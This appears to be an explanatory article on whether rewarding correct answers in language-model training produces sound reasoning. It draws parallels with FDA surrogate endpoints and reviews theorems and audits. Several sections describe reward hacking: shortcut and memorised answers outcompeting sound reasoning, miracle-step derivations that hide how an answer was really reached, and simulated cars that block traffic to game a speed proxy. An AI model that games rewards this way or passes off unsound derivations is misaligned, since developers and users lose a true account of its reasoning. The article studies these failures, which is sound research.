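In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal childhood muscle disease, against the advice of its scientific staff. The evidence was a small increase in dystrophin, the protein that patients lack. The agency later approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate. In November 2025, the company Sarepta announced that the confirmatory trial for two of them, golodirsen and casimersen, had not shown a statistically significant improvement in its main measure of muscle function. By then golodirsen had been on sale for almost six years.

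The case for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was even weaker when the FDA approved it in 2021. The drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease, but the agency's statisticians found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' mental decline in its trials. Three outside advisers resigned, Medicare restricted payment for the drug, and the manufacturer later took it off the market. But in a trial of 1,795 people, a related drug, lecanemab, removed amyloid and slowed decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months. Removing amyloid can therefore accompany some benefit, though doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of that size.

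#### New rules

Congress responded to cases like these in December 2022. A new law lets the FDA insist that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, requires companies to report progress every six months, and makes it simpler to withdraw drugs that fail. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what "under way" means. The agency generally expects a trial to have started enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date.

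Draft guidance from August 2025 recommends that companies assess overall survival in every randomised cancer trial, even if the trial mainly measures something else, so that they can detect a drug that delays progression but shortens lives. This is less demanding than requiring proof that patients live longer, and smaller trials may still miss a moderate increase in deaths.

Bevacizumab shows how well the system can work when confirmatory trials start early. AVADO and RIBBON-1 had already begun when the FDA approved the drug for breast cancer, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*. The agency had their results in November 2009, less than two years after approving the drug, and revoked the approval two years later.

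Makena's confirmatory trial had also begun before approval, in 2009, but it didn't finish until 2018. American doctors were already recommending the hormone, and few women wanted to risk receiving a placebo when they could get the drug from their own doctor. After the trial failed, the manufacturer contested the drug's withdrawal, which took another four years. The new law should make withdrawal faster, but approval can still make a confirmatory trial harder to complete.

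## Theorems on when rewarding answers produces sound reasoning

Researchers can prove results about how RLVR affects a model's reasoning because its update rule is a short formula. In medicine, nobody can write equations for everything a drug does to a patient, so doctors have to run trials to learn whether a surrogate is valid. The RLVR proofs rest on assumptions about the model and the problems, and how well they apply to real training depends heavily on whether those assumptions are realistic.

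### A proof that training favours sound traces

The most encouraging theorem is in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the procedure Guo and colleagues used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In GRPO, a solution's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of the others in its group. Wen and colleagues omit the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which simplifies the algebra.

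For a single problem, let $p$ be the share of the model's traces that are sound. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. (These are $q_1$ and $q_0$ in the 1,000-problem example.) Wen and colleagues' key assumption is that $\alpha > \beta$. They also assume that the group is large enough for its average and standard deviation to be close to their long-run values, and that the rewards are not all the same.

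The average reward is then

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

A sound trace earns $\alpha$ on average and an unsound one earns $\beta$. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, gives the expected advantages:

$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the expression on the left is positive and the one on the right is negative, so updates push the model towards sound traces on average. Suppose one problem had the rates of the old recipe in the 1,000-problem example, where 47.5% of traces were sound, 95% of the sound traces reached the right answer, and 10% of the unsound ones did. The expected advantage would be about +0.89 for a sound trace and −0.81 for an unsound one. The result also holds when sound traces are rare. If only one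 trace in 100 were sound, with the other rates unchanged, a sound trace's expected advantage would be about +2.7, so each one would get a stronger push.

Wen and colleagues conclude that $p$ rises with every update. This conclusion needs a further assumption, because a network uses the same parameters for all its traces, so an update meant for one trace also changes the others. They also note that the theorem covers only the problems used in training.

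The proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "sound", so it works for any feature of a trace that correlates with correct answers. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer during training. The same argument can therefore apply to unwanted features.

### Shortcuts hidden in the average

The rate $\beta$ is an average over all unsound traces, and it may be much higher for some kinds than for others. Suppose a model's traces on some problem fall into three groups, with these invented numbers.

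| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Right answers | Advantage before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | +0.39 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 95% | +0.44 |
| Other errors | 50% | 10% | −0.41 |

The average reward is 0.51. Unsound traces as a whole are right 34% of the time (0.24 out of 0.70), far less often than sound ones, so the assumption holds. Sound traces will become more common, as the theorem predicts, but shortcuts have the largest advantage. The standard deviation is about 0.5, so dividing by it roughly doubles all three advantages without changing their order.

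A shortcut can plausibly be more reliable than sound reasoning. A long derivation offers many chances for an arithmetic slip, which a model that has memorised the answer avoids. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a model trained on outcomes scored significantly lower when its reasoning also had to be correct. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias from earlier training may happen to produce correct answers, and that GRPO could then reinforce that bias.

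To see where this leads, one can follow the three groups with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO in similar terms, with a type of solution spreading when its advantage is above average. If $w_i$ is the share of group $i$, $r_i$ its success rate and $\bar r$ the average reward, then

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w_i(t) \propto w_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$$

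Dividing by the standard deviation would change only the speed. In one unit of time, a group that always succeeds grows about 2.7-fold relative to one that never succeeds.

| Time | Sound | Shortcut | Other errors | Accuracy | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 51% | 34% |
| 2 | 48% | 36% | 16% | 79% | 68% |
| 4.3 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% | 0% | 93% | 95% |
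| 50 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 94% | 95% |

At first, sound traces and shortcuts both become more common as other errors become rarer. By time 4.3, shortcuts outnumber other errors 16 to 1, so unsound traces reach the correct answer 90% of the time and the theorem's assumption no longer holds. Sound reasoning declines from then on, while accuracy continues to rise towards 95%. This is the surrogate paradox within a single training run, and a team that tracked only accuracy would see steady progress.

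Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, as the model drops spurious routes to the answer. But if the success rate of each group stays fixed, $\beta$ can only rise, because selection also favours the more successful traces among the unsound ones. For $\beta$ to fall, training would have to make unsound traces less successful than they were. Training might also make sound reasoning more reliable. In this example, if sound traces came to be right more than 95% of the time, they would eventually overtake the shortcuts, however common the shortcuts had become.

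Ordinary gradient updates don't follow the replicator equation exactly. If the model had one adjustable score for each group, each update to a group's score would also be proportional to how common the group is. The updates would be proportional to 0.3 × 0.39 = 0.117 for sound traces and 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088 for shortcuts, so sound traces would gain on shortcuts at first. But *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that the probability also eventually concentrates on the best-rewarded group under these updates.

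### When sound traces and shortcuts do equally well

If shortcuts and sound traces both reach the right answer 90% of the time, the ratio of sound traces to shortcuts stays at 3 to 2 under the replicator equation. As the other errors disappear, sound traces rise from 30% and level off at 60%, while the remaining 40% of traces still rely on shortcuts.

In practice the ratio is unlikely to stay fixed. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO gives larger expected updates to correct solutions that are already common, while rare ones go unsampled and become rarer. The ratio can also change by chance. In simulations of GRPO with three strategies, *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) found that the mix drifted at random until one strategy took over. With batches of 16 this took about 4,700 steps in the median run, and with batches of 64 it had not happened after 5,000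 steps. If the drift favours neither sound nor unsound reasoning, sound reasoning has a 60% chance of taking over in this example, because it starts with 60% of the successful traces.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies such ties by assuming that training finds the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing the next piece of text). Xu proves that when two actions are exactly tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one to the other. When simplifying 16/64, dividing the top and bottom by 16 and striking out the sixes both give 1/4 and earn the full reward. A tiny penalty for length could make striking out the sixes the only optimal solution, because it takes fewer words. A tiny bonus for valid steps would instead make dividing by 16 the only optimal solution.

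Xu also considers a training reward that omits something the designer wanted, such as valid reasoning. Suppose the trained model regularly reaches a point where another action would be just as good by the training reward and better by the omitted part. Xu proves that the model is then worse than it could be by the full standard, even though it's optimal by the training reward. This doesn't show that training favors invented justifications over real ones. Xu suggests that models take the easy route, but an exact tie in training reward gives no reason to expect either route.

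A small extra reward for sound traces can therefore serve as a tie-breaker. How small it can be depends on how close the tie is and how well the grader distinguishes sound traces from shortcuts. In the three-group example, shortcuts lead by 5 percentage points, so a bonus given only to sound traces has to be worth more than 0.05 of a correct answer. If an automatic judge gave the bonus to 90% of sound traces but also to 60% of shortcuts, the bonus would have to exceed 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. If the judge accepted shortcuts as often as sound traces, no bonus would be large enough.

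### A correlation that holds only at the start

Wen's assumption that $\alpha > \beta$ is equivalent to a positive correlation between right answers and sound reasoning. In the three-group example, the correlation is 0.51 at the start, 0 at time 4.3 and negative after that. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, the model in the example is not reward hacking at time 20, when 36% of its traces are sound, but it is at time 50, when 11% are.

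Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings, and in all of them the correlation broke down under training. In one, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The true goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But the self-driving cars learned to block the entrance to the motorway, which let the traffic already on it move freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The score for commute time, where higher is better, fell from −2,280 to about −57,000.

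They also proved a limit on how much damage optimising a proxy can do. With accuracy as the proxy and soundness as the true reward, it reads

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\sigma_T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta S$ and $\Delta T$ are the changes in accuracy and soundness since the start, $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ are the initial standard deviations, and $r$ is the initial correlation. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the model has moved. It is the average ratio of a solution's new probability to its old one, taken over solutions sampled from the new model, minus 1.

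Suppose a team samples solutions from the starting model in the three-group example, keeps only those with correct answers, and trains the model to reproduce them in the same proportions. Accuracy rises from 51% to 100%, and each remaining solution becomes about 1.96 times as likely as before, so $\chi^2$ is 0.96. The theorem guarantees that at least 42% of the new traces are sound, compared with 30% for the starting model. The true figure is 53% (0.27 out of 0.51). The team can calculate the guarantee without grading any of the new traces.

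GRPO in the replicator model does worse by this measure. At time 2, accuracy has risen to 79% and soundness to 48%, but the bound allows soundness to have fallen to 28%. The guarantee weakens as the model changes more for each point of accuracy gained.

This is why Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on $\chi^2$. It grows faster than the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when a model produces text that the starting model was very unlikely to produce. In the traffic simulation, the best version of their penalty improved the commute score to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy. They also trained a language model on a learned reward and scored it with a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. That score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with their penalty and 16.8 with KL.

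In the three-group example, a KL penalty has the same effect as stopping training early. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the mixture that best balances reward against the penalty is exactly the one that the replicator equation reaches at time $1/\lambda$. A weight of 0.23 would give the mixture at the peak of sound reasoning, and a weight of 0.02 would give the mixture in the last row of the table. To choose the right weight, a developer would need to know the success rate of the shortcuts.

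### Learning the steps from the answer

So far the model has chosen between whole traces, but a real model writes one step at a time. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analyse a simplified model that picks one of several known operations at each step and trains only on its successful attempts. They prove that training reinforces an operation if the model succeeds more often when it picks that operation than when it doesn't. If the correct operation has a large enough advantage at every step, the model learns the whole correct sequence, and the number of updates needed grows with the square of the sequence's length.

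The advantage depends on the model as well as the problem. Suppose a question has four options, and a correct first step leads to a calculation that the model completes only 10% of the time, while guessing immediately is right 25% of the time. Training will then discourage the correct first step, because the model isn't yet good enough at the calculation that follows. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor starting model can settle on a wrong sequence in this way even when the right one is very simple.

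#### Following a chain to its end

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a positive result for a real but tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model receives a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of $n$ points each, and a starting point on one of them. It must name the last point of that chain. It may write down other points first, and it earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct.

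If a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve this task reliably in any fixed number of steps. Without that limit, even a one-layer transformer can solve it almost perfectly by writing out its steps. The obvious method is to follow the arrows one at a time. But a model can also earn nearly full reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain for any number of steps, because the reward depends only on where it ends up.

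Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the direct method if enough training examples start close to the end of a chain. Training time then grows only with the square of $n$, and the trained model follows the arrows on examples of any difficulty, including those with starting points it never saw in training. Without such easy examples, the model's behaviour barely changes until training time is exponential in $n$.

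The easy examples matter because they give an untrained model something to learn from. At first, the model moves forward slightly more often than backward, but it sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it starts one step from the end, a forward move wins the reward immediately, so training reinforces that move. Because the model treats all points alike, it also becomes more likely to move forward everywhere else. If the untrained model starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump between chains along the way and finish on the right one about half the time, whatever it does at any particular step. In Wen's terms, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are then almost equal, so there is almost nothing to learn from.

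The theorem assumes a single layer, a simplified form of attention, exact gradients and an initial preference for moving forward. Experiments suggest that its conclusion also holds under less restrictive conditions. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. They evaluated all three versions below on the same test, with problems of difficulty 15.

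| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on very easy problems also failed. On a version of the task with a single chain of dependent variables, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the efficient step-by-step method.

This is the closest thing to a proof that outcome rewards can teach sound reasoning from a weak start. The model can't reliably get the answer without its written steps, so the answer depends on them, which is part of what faithfulness requires. But the task leaves little room for the failure that matters most here, a right answer reached through unsound reasoning. The points are shuffled every time, so the model can't memorise answers, and the main alternative to the direct method is valid but long-winded. A model could, however, memorise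 the answer to a school mathematics problem if that answer appears all over the internet.

### Whether step-by-step rewards contain more information

If answers contain too little information about the steps, a developer could pay people to grade each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this is less necessary than it seems. They compare a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total at the end. From totals alone, the second learner can estimate the value of any policy with an error of at most about

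$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how much more often the policy visits any situation and takes a given action there than the recorded attempts did. If everything else stays the same, twice as many steps require eight times as much data. That is a polynomial cost, when many researchers had feared an exponential one.

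The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. A learner might overestimate the rewards before that point and underestimate those after it, so the errors cancel in one attempt. But other attempts combine different beginnings with different endings, and the errors can't cancel in all of them.

The result might seem to show that answers are as good as step-by-step grading for teaching sound reasoning. It doesn't, because of how Jia and colleagues define the two kinds of reward. The outcome is the sum of the step rewards:

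$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h$$

Their process reward therefore only divides the outcome reward among the steps. A solution that strikes out the sixes in 16/64 has a correct answer and a total reward of 1, so its step rewards must add up to 1, as a valid solution's do. Both kinds of reward favour the same policies. A reward for soundness would give the invalid solution a lower total, and no amount of data on answers could reveal that difference. Jia and colleagues mention that step-by-step feedback can correct mistakes in solutions with correct answers, but their formal definitions omit this benefit.

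The same limitation applies to their other main result, a proof that a developer can use a policy's "advantage function" as a process reward without changing which policy is best. This function measures how much a step raises the chance of eventual success, which developers can estimate by completing a partial solution many times and counting the right answers. The first step of a reliable shortcut therefore gets a high score.

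Even for learning to get answers right, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for language models than for systems such as robots. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, but a language model's situation is the entire text so far, and once two texts differ, they stay different. Jia and colleagues note that coverage then has to hold for whole solutions. If the desired policy is twice as likely as the recorded one to choose the right token (a word or part of a word) at each of 100 points, $C$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the positive result to learners that collect their own data, but they also construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from step rewards.

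*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, using labels that do mark whether each step is valid. The information that a final outcome provides about an early step shrinks by a constant factor with every step in between. In an example with 10,000 observations, a learner can judge steps up to about 47 places before the end if the factor is 0.85, and up to 72 if it is 0.90. For steps further back, the data needed grows exponentially. But where every step has to be valid, Emadi assumes that an attempt succeeds only if all its steps are valid, which rules out false positives. So the result explains why a model may fail to learn good early steps, but it doesn't explain why a model might learn invalid steps that still lead to a correct answer.

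### What has to be true for the theorems to apply

For an outcome reward to produce sound reasoning, sound traces have to reach the correct answer more often than every kind of unsound trace the model might come to use. If they only beat the average unsound trace, that is enough for an early improvement but not for a lasting one. The stronger condition has to hold on each problem, since GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and it has to keep holding as the model changes. A developer can test it by sorting unsound traces by type of error and comparing each type's success rate with that of sound traces at several checkpoints.

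At the start of training, the model must also write some sound traces and finish them successfully often enough for the correct steps to be rewarded. The training set must include problems short enough for a single good step to affect the result. These conditions are fairly easy to meet by training the model on worked solutions beforehand and mixing in easier problems.

If sound reasoning and a shortcut are tied, training needs something besides the answer to favour sound reasoning, such as a bonus from a grader that can tell the two apart. If the shortcut is ahead, the bonus has to be larger than the shortcut's lead, or training has to stop while the correlation measured at the start still holds.

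Nobody can fully check the success rates in advance, because a shortcut may be too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose one trace in 10,000 uses a shortcut that works 95% of the time, while 30% of traces are sound. If sound traces are right 90% of the time, then under the replicator equation the shortcut takes about 160 units of time to become as common as sound reasoning, far longer than any period in the table above. On a harder problem, where sound traces are right only 40% of the time, it takes about 15 units. A real training run may never sample such a rare trace, but if it does, the shortcut will spread fastest on the problems where the model's sound reasoning is least reliable.

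## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

The theorems depend on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, which people can only find out by reading solutions. Since 2022, several teams have checked the reasoning behind correct answers. The share they found flawed ranges from almost none to nearly all, largely because the teams chose different problems and applied different standards.

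Most teams report a false-positive rate, the share of correct answers that have unsound reasoning. (Medical statisticians call this the false discovery rate.) In the 1,000-problem example, this rate was 10% under the old recipe and 40% under the new one.

### The first audits

Google trained the language model Minerva on mathematical web pages and papers. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) read Minerva's solutions to 100 random questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. They counted a correct answer as a false positive if the reasoning was incomplete or incorrect.

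| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average is low because it gives more weight to the levels where Minerva got more answers right. The 30% figure for level 5 is also very uncertain, because with 20 questions at each level it represents six solutions at most. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%.

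Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did the same on a much larger scale in *ProcessBench*. They collected solutions from 12 openly available models and asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step. A missing justification counted as an error if it affected the solution's validity.

| Problem set | Correct answers checked | Share with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
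| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

Every model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning more often when the problems were harder. Zheng and colleagues believed they were the first to show this, although the smaller Minerva audit had already suggested the same pattern.

The true rates may be even higher. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same verdict, and this rule removed about 30% of the solutions. It probably removed a larger share of flawed solutions than of sound ones, because annotators who thought a solution was flawed also had to agree on the first wrong step.

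### Many attempts at the same problem

A model that tries a problem hundreds of times may reach the correct answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked answers at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, but with 256 attempts per problem it would get at least one right answer on about 23% of the problems.

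Minerva correctly answered 27.6% of the MATH problems when given one attempt at each, and 84.5% when given 256 attempts and only one had to be right. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that, on problems where only one attempt succeeded and the model's most common answer was wrong, 30% of the successes were false positives, meaning correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Excluding false positives, they estimated that Minerva solved more than 68% of the problems within 256 attempts.

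In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether better ways of choosing among many attempts would eliminate correct answers with flawed reasoning. They tested general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with up to 256 attempts per problem. Annotators looked for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore slips that did not affect the answer.

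More attempts raised accuracy, but they didn't close the gap between accuracy measured by a program and the lower accuracy found when people read the solutions. The gap was widest when one right answer among all the attempts counted as solving the problem. Specialised training mattered more than size. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate of false positives (correct answers with flawed reasoning) than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

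One of the Llama solutions shows that a correct answer may need little reasoning. The problem was to find a ratio of two large sums over pairs of sets. The model wrote seven headings, such as "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula", with a few sentences under each about what it would do. It never wrote down a formula, but it gave the correct answer, 245.

### Six kinds of flaw

In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang and colleagues classified the flaws in 680 solutions, four for each of 170 competition problems, from a four-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaw types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions and revised the list.

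| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing a rule on 1, 2 and 3, then asserting it for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working, then suddenly the correct answer | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
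| Outcome irrelevance | Finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

These flaws aren't equally serious. Adding the missing check on $x$ would take one line, but a miracle step leaves no argument to repair. In one published example, the audit applies a stricter standard than the definition of soundness used here. The solution derives its answer correctly, then makes a slip while checking the result, and the audit counts it as a false positive. It would pass under our definition because the steps before the check already establish the answer.

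Mang and colleagues also published human verdicts on 859 solutions with correct final answers from this model and a differently trained version of it. The annotators rejected 35% of the solutions overall. They rejected 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC (another American contest) and 53% on OlympiadBench.

#### Stronger models on 32 hard questions

To see whether stronger models have the same weakness, Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 then answered each question once, and people read the results.

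| Model | Flawed solutions among correct answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

These rates are much higher than the same models would have on ordinary problems, because the selection kept only questions that can be answered correctly through flawed reasoning. Suppose that 100 questions in a pool of 1,000 are of this kind, and that a model's false-positive rate is 40% on those and 5% on the rest. If the model gets the same share of both kinds right, its false-positive rate is 8.5% across the whole pool, compared with 40% in an audit of only the 100.

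The table shows that strong models still sometimes reached correct answers through flawed solutions. It is weaker evidence for the ranking because the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 4% to 32% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 69% for o4-mini. The annotators also noted that o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, so some of its apparent flaws may be steps it left out of the text.

In one of the 32 questions, four corners of two rectangles, D, E, C and F, lay on a line, and the task was to find the length CE. No model's solution accounted for the possible orders of those four points. This omission would make the solutions unacceptable as proofs, but it might not matter to someone who wants only the length.

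#### Recalling the answer without the reasoning

A miracle step is easier to explain if the model already had the answer. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the small model give a final answer without any working, and collecting its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. Sixty-four random guesses would include the correct answer to an AIME problem only 6.4% of the time.

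The figure was 83% for problems where the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive. This fits the idea that the model recalls an answer from its training data and attaches it to a derivation that doesn't lead there. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the annotators had found only 21 miracle steps and the 20-point difference could partly be luck. The model may also have narrowed the answer down from features of the question without having seen it before, and Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational.

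Changing the numbers in a problem is a more direct test for memorisation. Lewkowycz and colleagues changed either the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that Minerva could solve, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. They also searched the mathematical web pages in Minerva's training data for 100 problems it had solved and found none of them. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain Minerva's false positives, though it may explain some false positives from later models, which were trained on far more data.

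### The chance of a lucky answer

Unlike the audits so far, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found almost no flawed reasoning behind correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. It found a great deal when models chose the better of two responses to a user. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation in 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a smaller model trained for such comparisons in 44%. The paper attributes the difference between the two tasks to the number of possible answers.

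Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let $s$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning. As before, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the rates at which sound and unsound reasoning lead to right answers. Then

$$P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{(1-s)\,q_0}{s\,q_1 + (1-s)\,q_0}$$

The numerator is the share of all solutions that are right by luck, and the denominator is the share that are right for any reason. The next table shows the formula's results with $q_1$ fixed at 95%.

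| Share of solutions with sound reasoning | $q_0$ = 0.1% (a random guess on AIME) | $q_0$ = 10% | $q_0$ = 50% (two options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 67% | 91% |

The false-positive rate rises as flawed reasoning becomes more likely to reach the correct answer. It also rises as sound solutions become rarer, even if flawed reasoning succeeds no more often than before. That is why audits find higher rates on harder problems.

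Mang's annotators found a false-positive rate of 41% on AIME. The rate would have been close to zero if unsound reasoning were no better than a random guess, but unsound reasoning usually isn't random. A model that extrapolates from three small cases, assumes that a figure is symmetrical or remembers an answer will be right far more often than the once in 1,000 attempts expected from guessing, so a large answer space rules out blind guessing but not these shortcuts.

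#### Four audits of MATH

The near-absence of false positives on MATH-500 also conflicts with other audits that used MATH problems.

| Audit | Solutions from | Graders | False-positive rate on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva | researchers | 8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | open models, mostly from 2024 | experts, three in agreement | 18.8% |
| Mang and colleagues | two versions of a small model | four annotators | 14% |
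| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | several models, some much stronger | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reference solution | close to 0 |

Part of the explanation is that models are stronger, so sound solutions to MATH problems are now very common. The grader's instructions probably matter too. Mang and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader, but they listed the six kinds of flaw in the prompt and asked it to flag anything imprecise. It rejected 94 of 316 correct MATH solutions, or 30%.

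The figures for two-way choices have the opposite weakness. An explanation counted as flawed if its main points differed from a human reviewer's, even if the model had chosen the right response for a good reason the reviewer hadn't mentioned. In a check of 49 examples, this method was correct on 45.

#### When hardly any solution is sound

The bottom row of the Bayes table describes how models handled olympiad problems in early 2025. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) gave five models the 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023. Seven evaluators read the solutions. Each was a former national olympiad medallist, or had or was working towards a relevant doctorate. Most of the problems ask for a proof, but some also have a definite final answer.

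| Model | Final answer correct | Fully correct solution, when the answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The false-positive rate was therefore between 86% and 100%. The figures 12.5% and 14.3% are one in eight and one in seven, so they probably come from few solutions. They can still be used to estimate $q_0$. If none of DeepSeek-R1's solutions was sound, its unsound solutions reached the right answer 63% of the time.

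Guessing works well here because olympiad answers are often simple. One problem in the paper asks for all functions that satisfy $f(x^2-y^2) = x f(x) - y f(y)$. The model tried a few simple forms, noticed that $f(x) = kx$ works and gave that as its answer, which is correct. The hard part is proving that no other function works, and comparing the final answer with an answer key can't show whether the model did that.

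These models are far behind those of late 2026, which have proved well-known open conjectures, so the rates shouldn't be taken as current. The arithmetic still applies to any model on problems where the model can guess the answer but seldom finds a sound solution.

### Results on models from 2026

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent audit, examined 3,528 solutions that 11 models gave to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some problems came from competitions and others from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. A panel of three language models flagged a solution if it replaced the essential step with a shortcut, such as a numerical search, a guessed formula or a remembered answer.

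The first two columns of figures below are from the paper. The other two follow from its published rates by division.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers that used a shortcut | Success rate of shortcuts | Success rate of other solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 46% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 42% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 48% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 26% | 47% |
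| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 43% | 42% |
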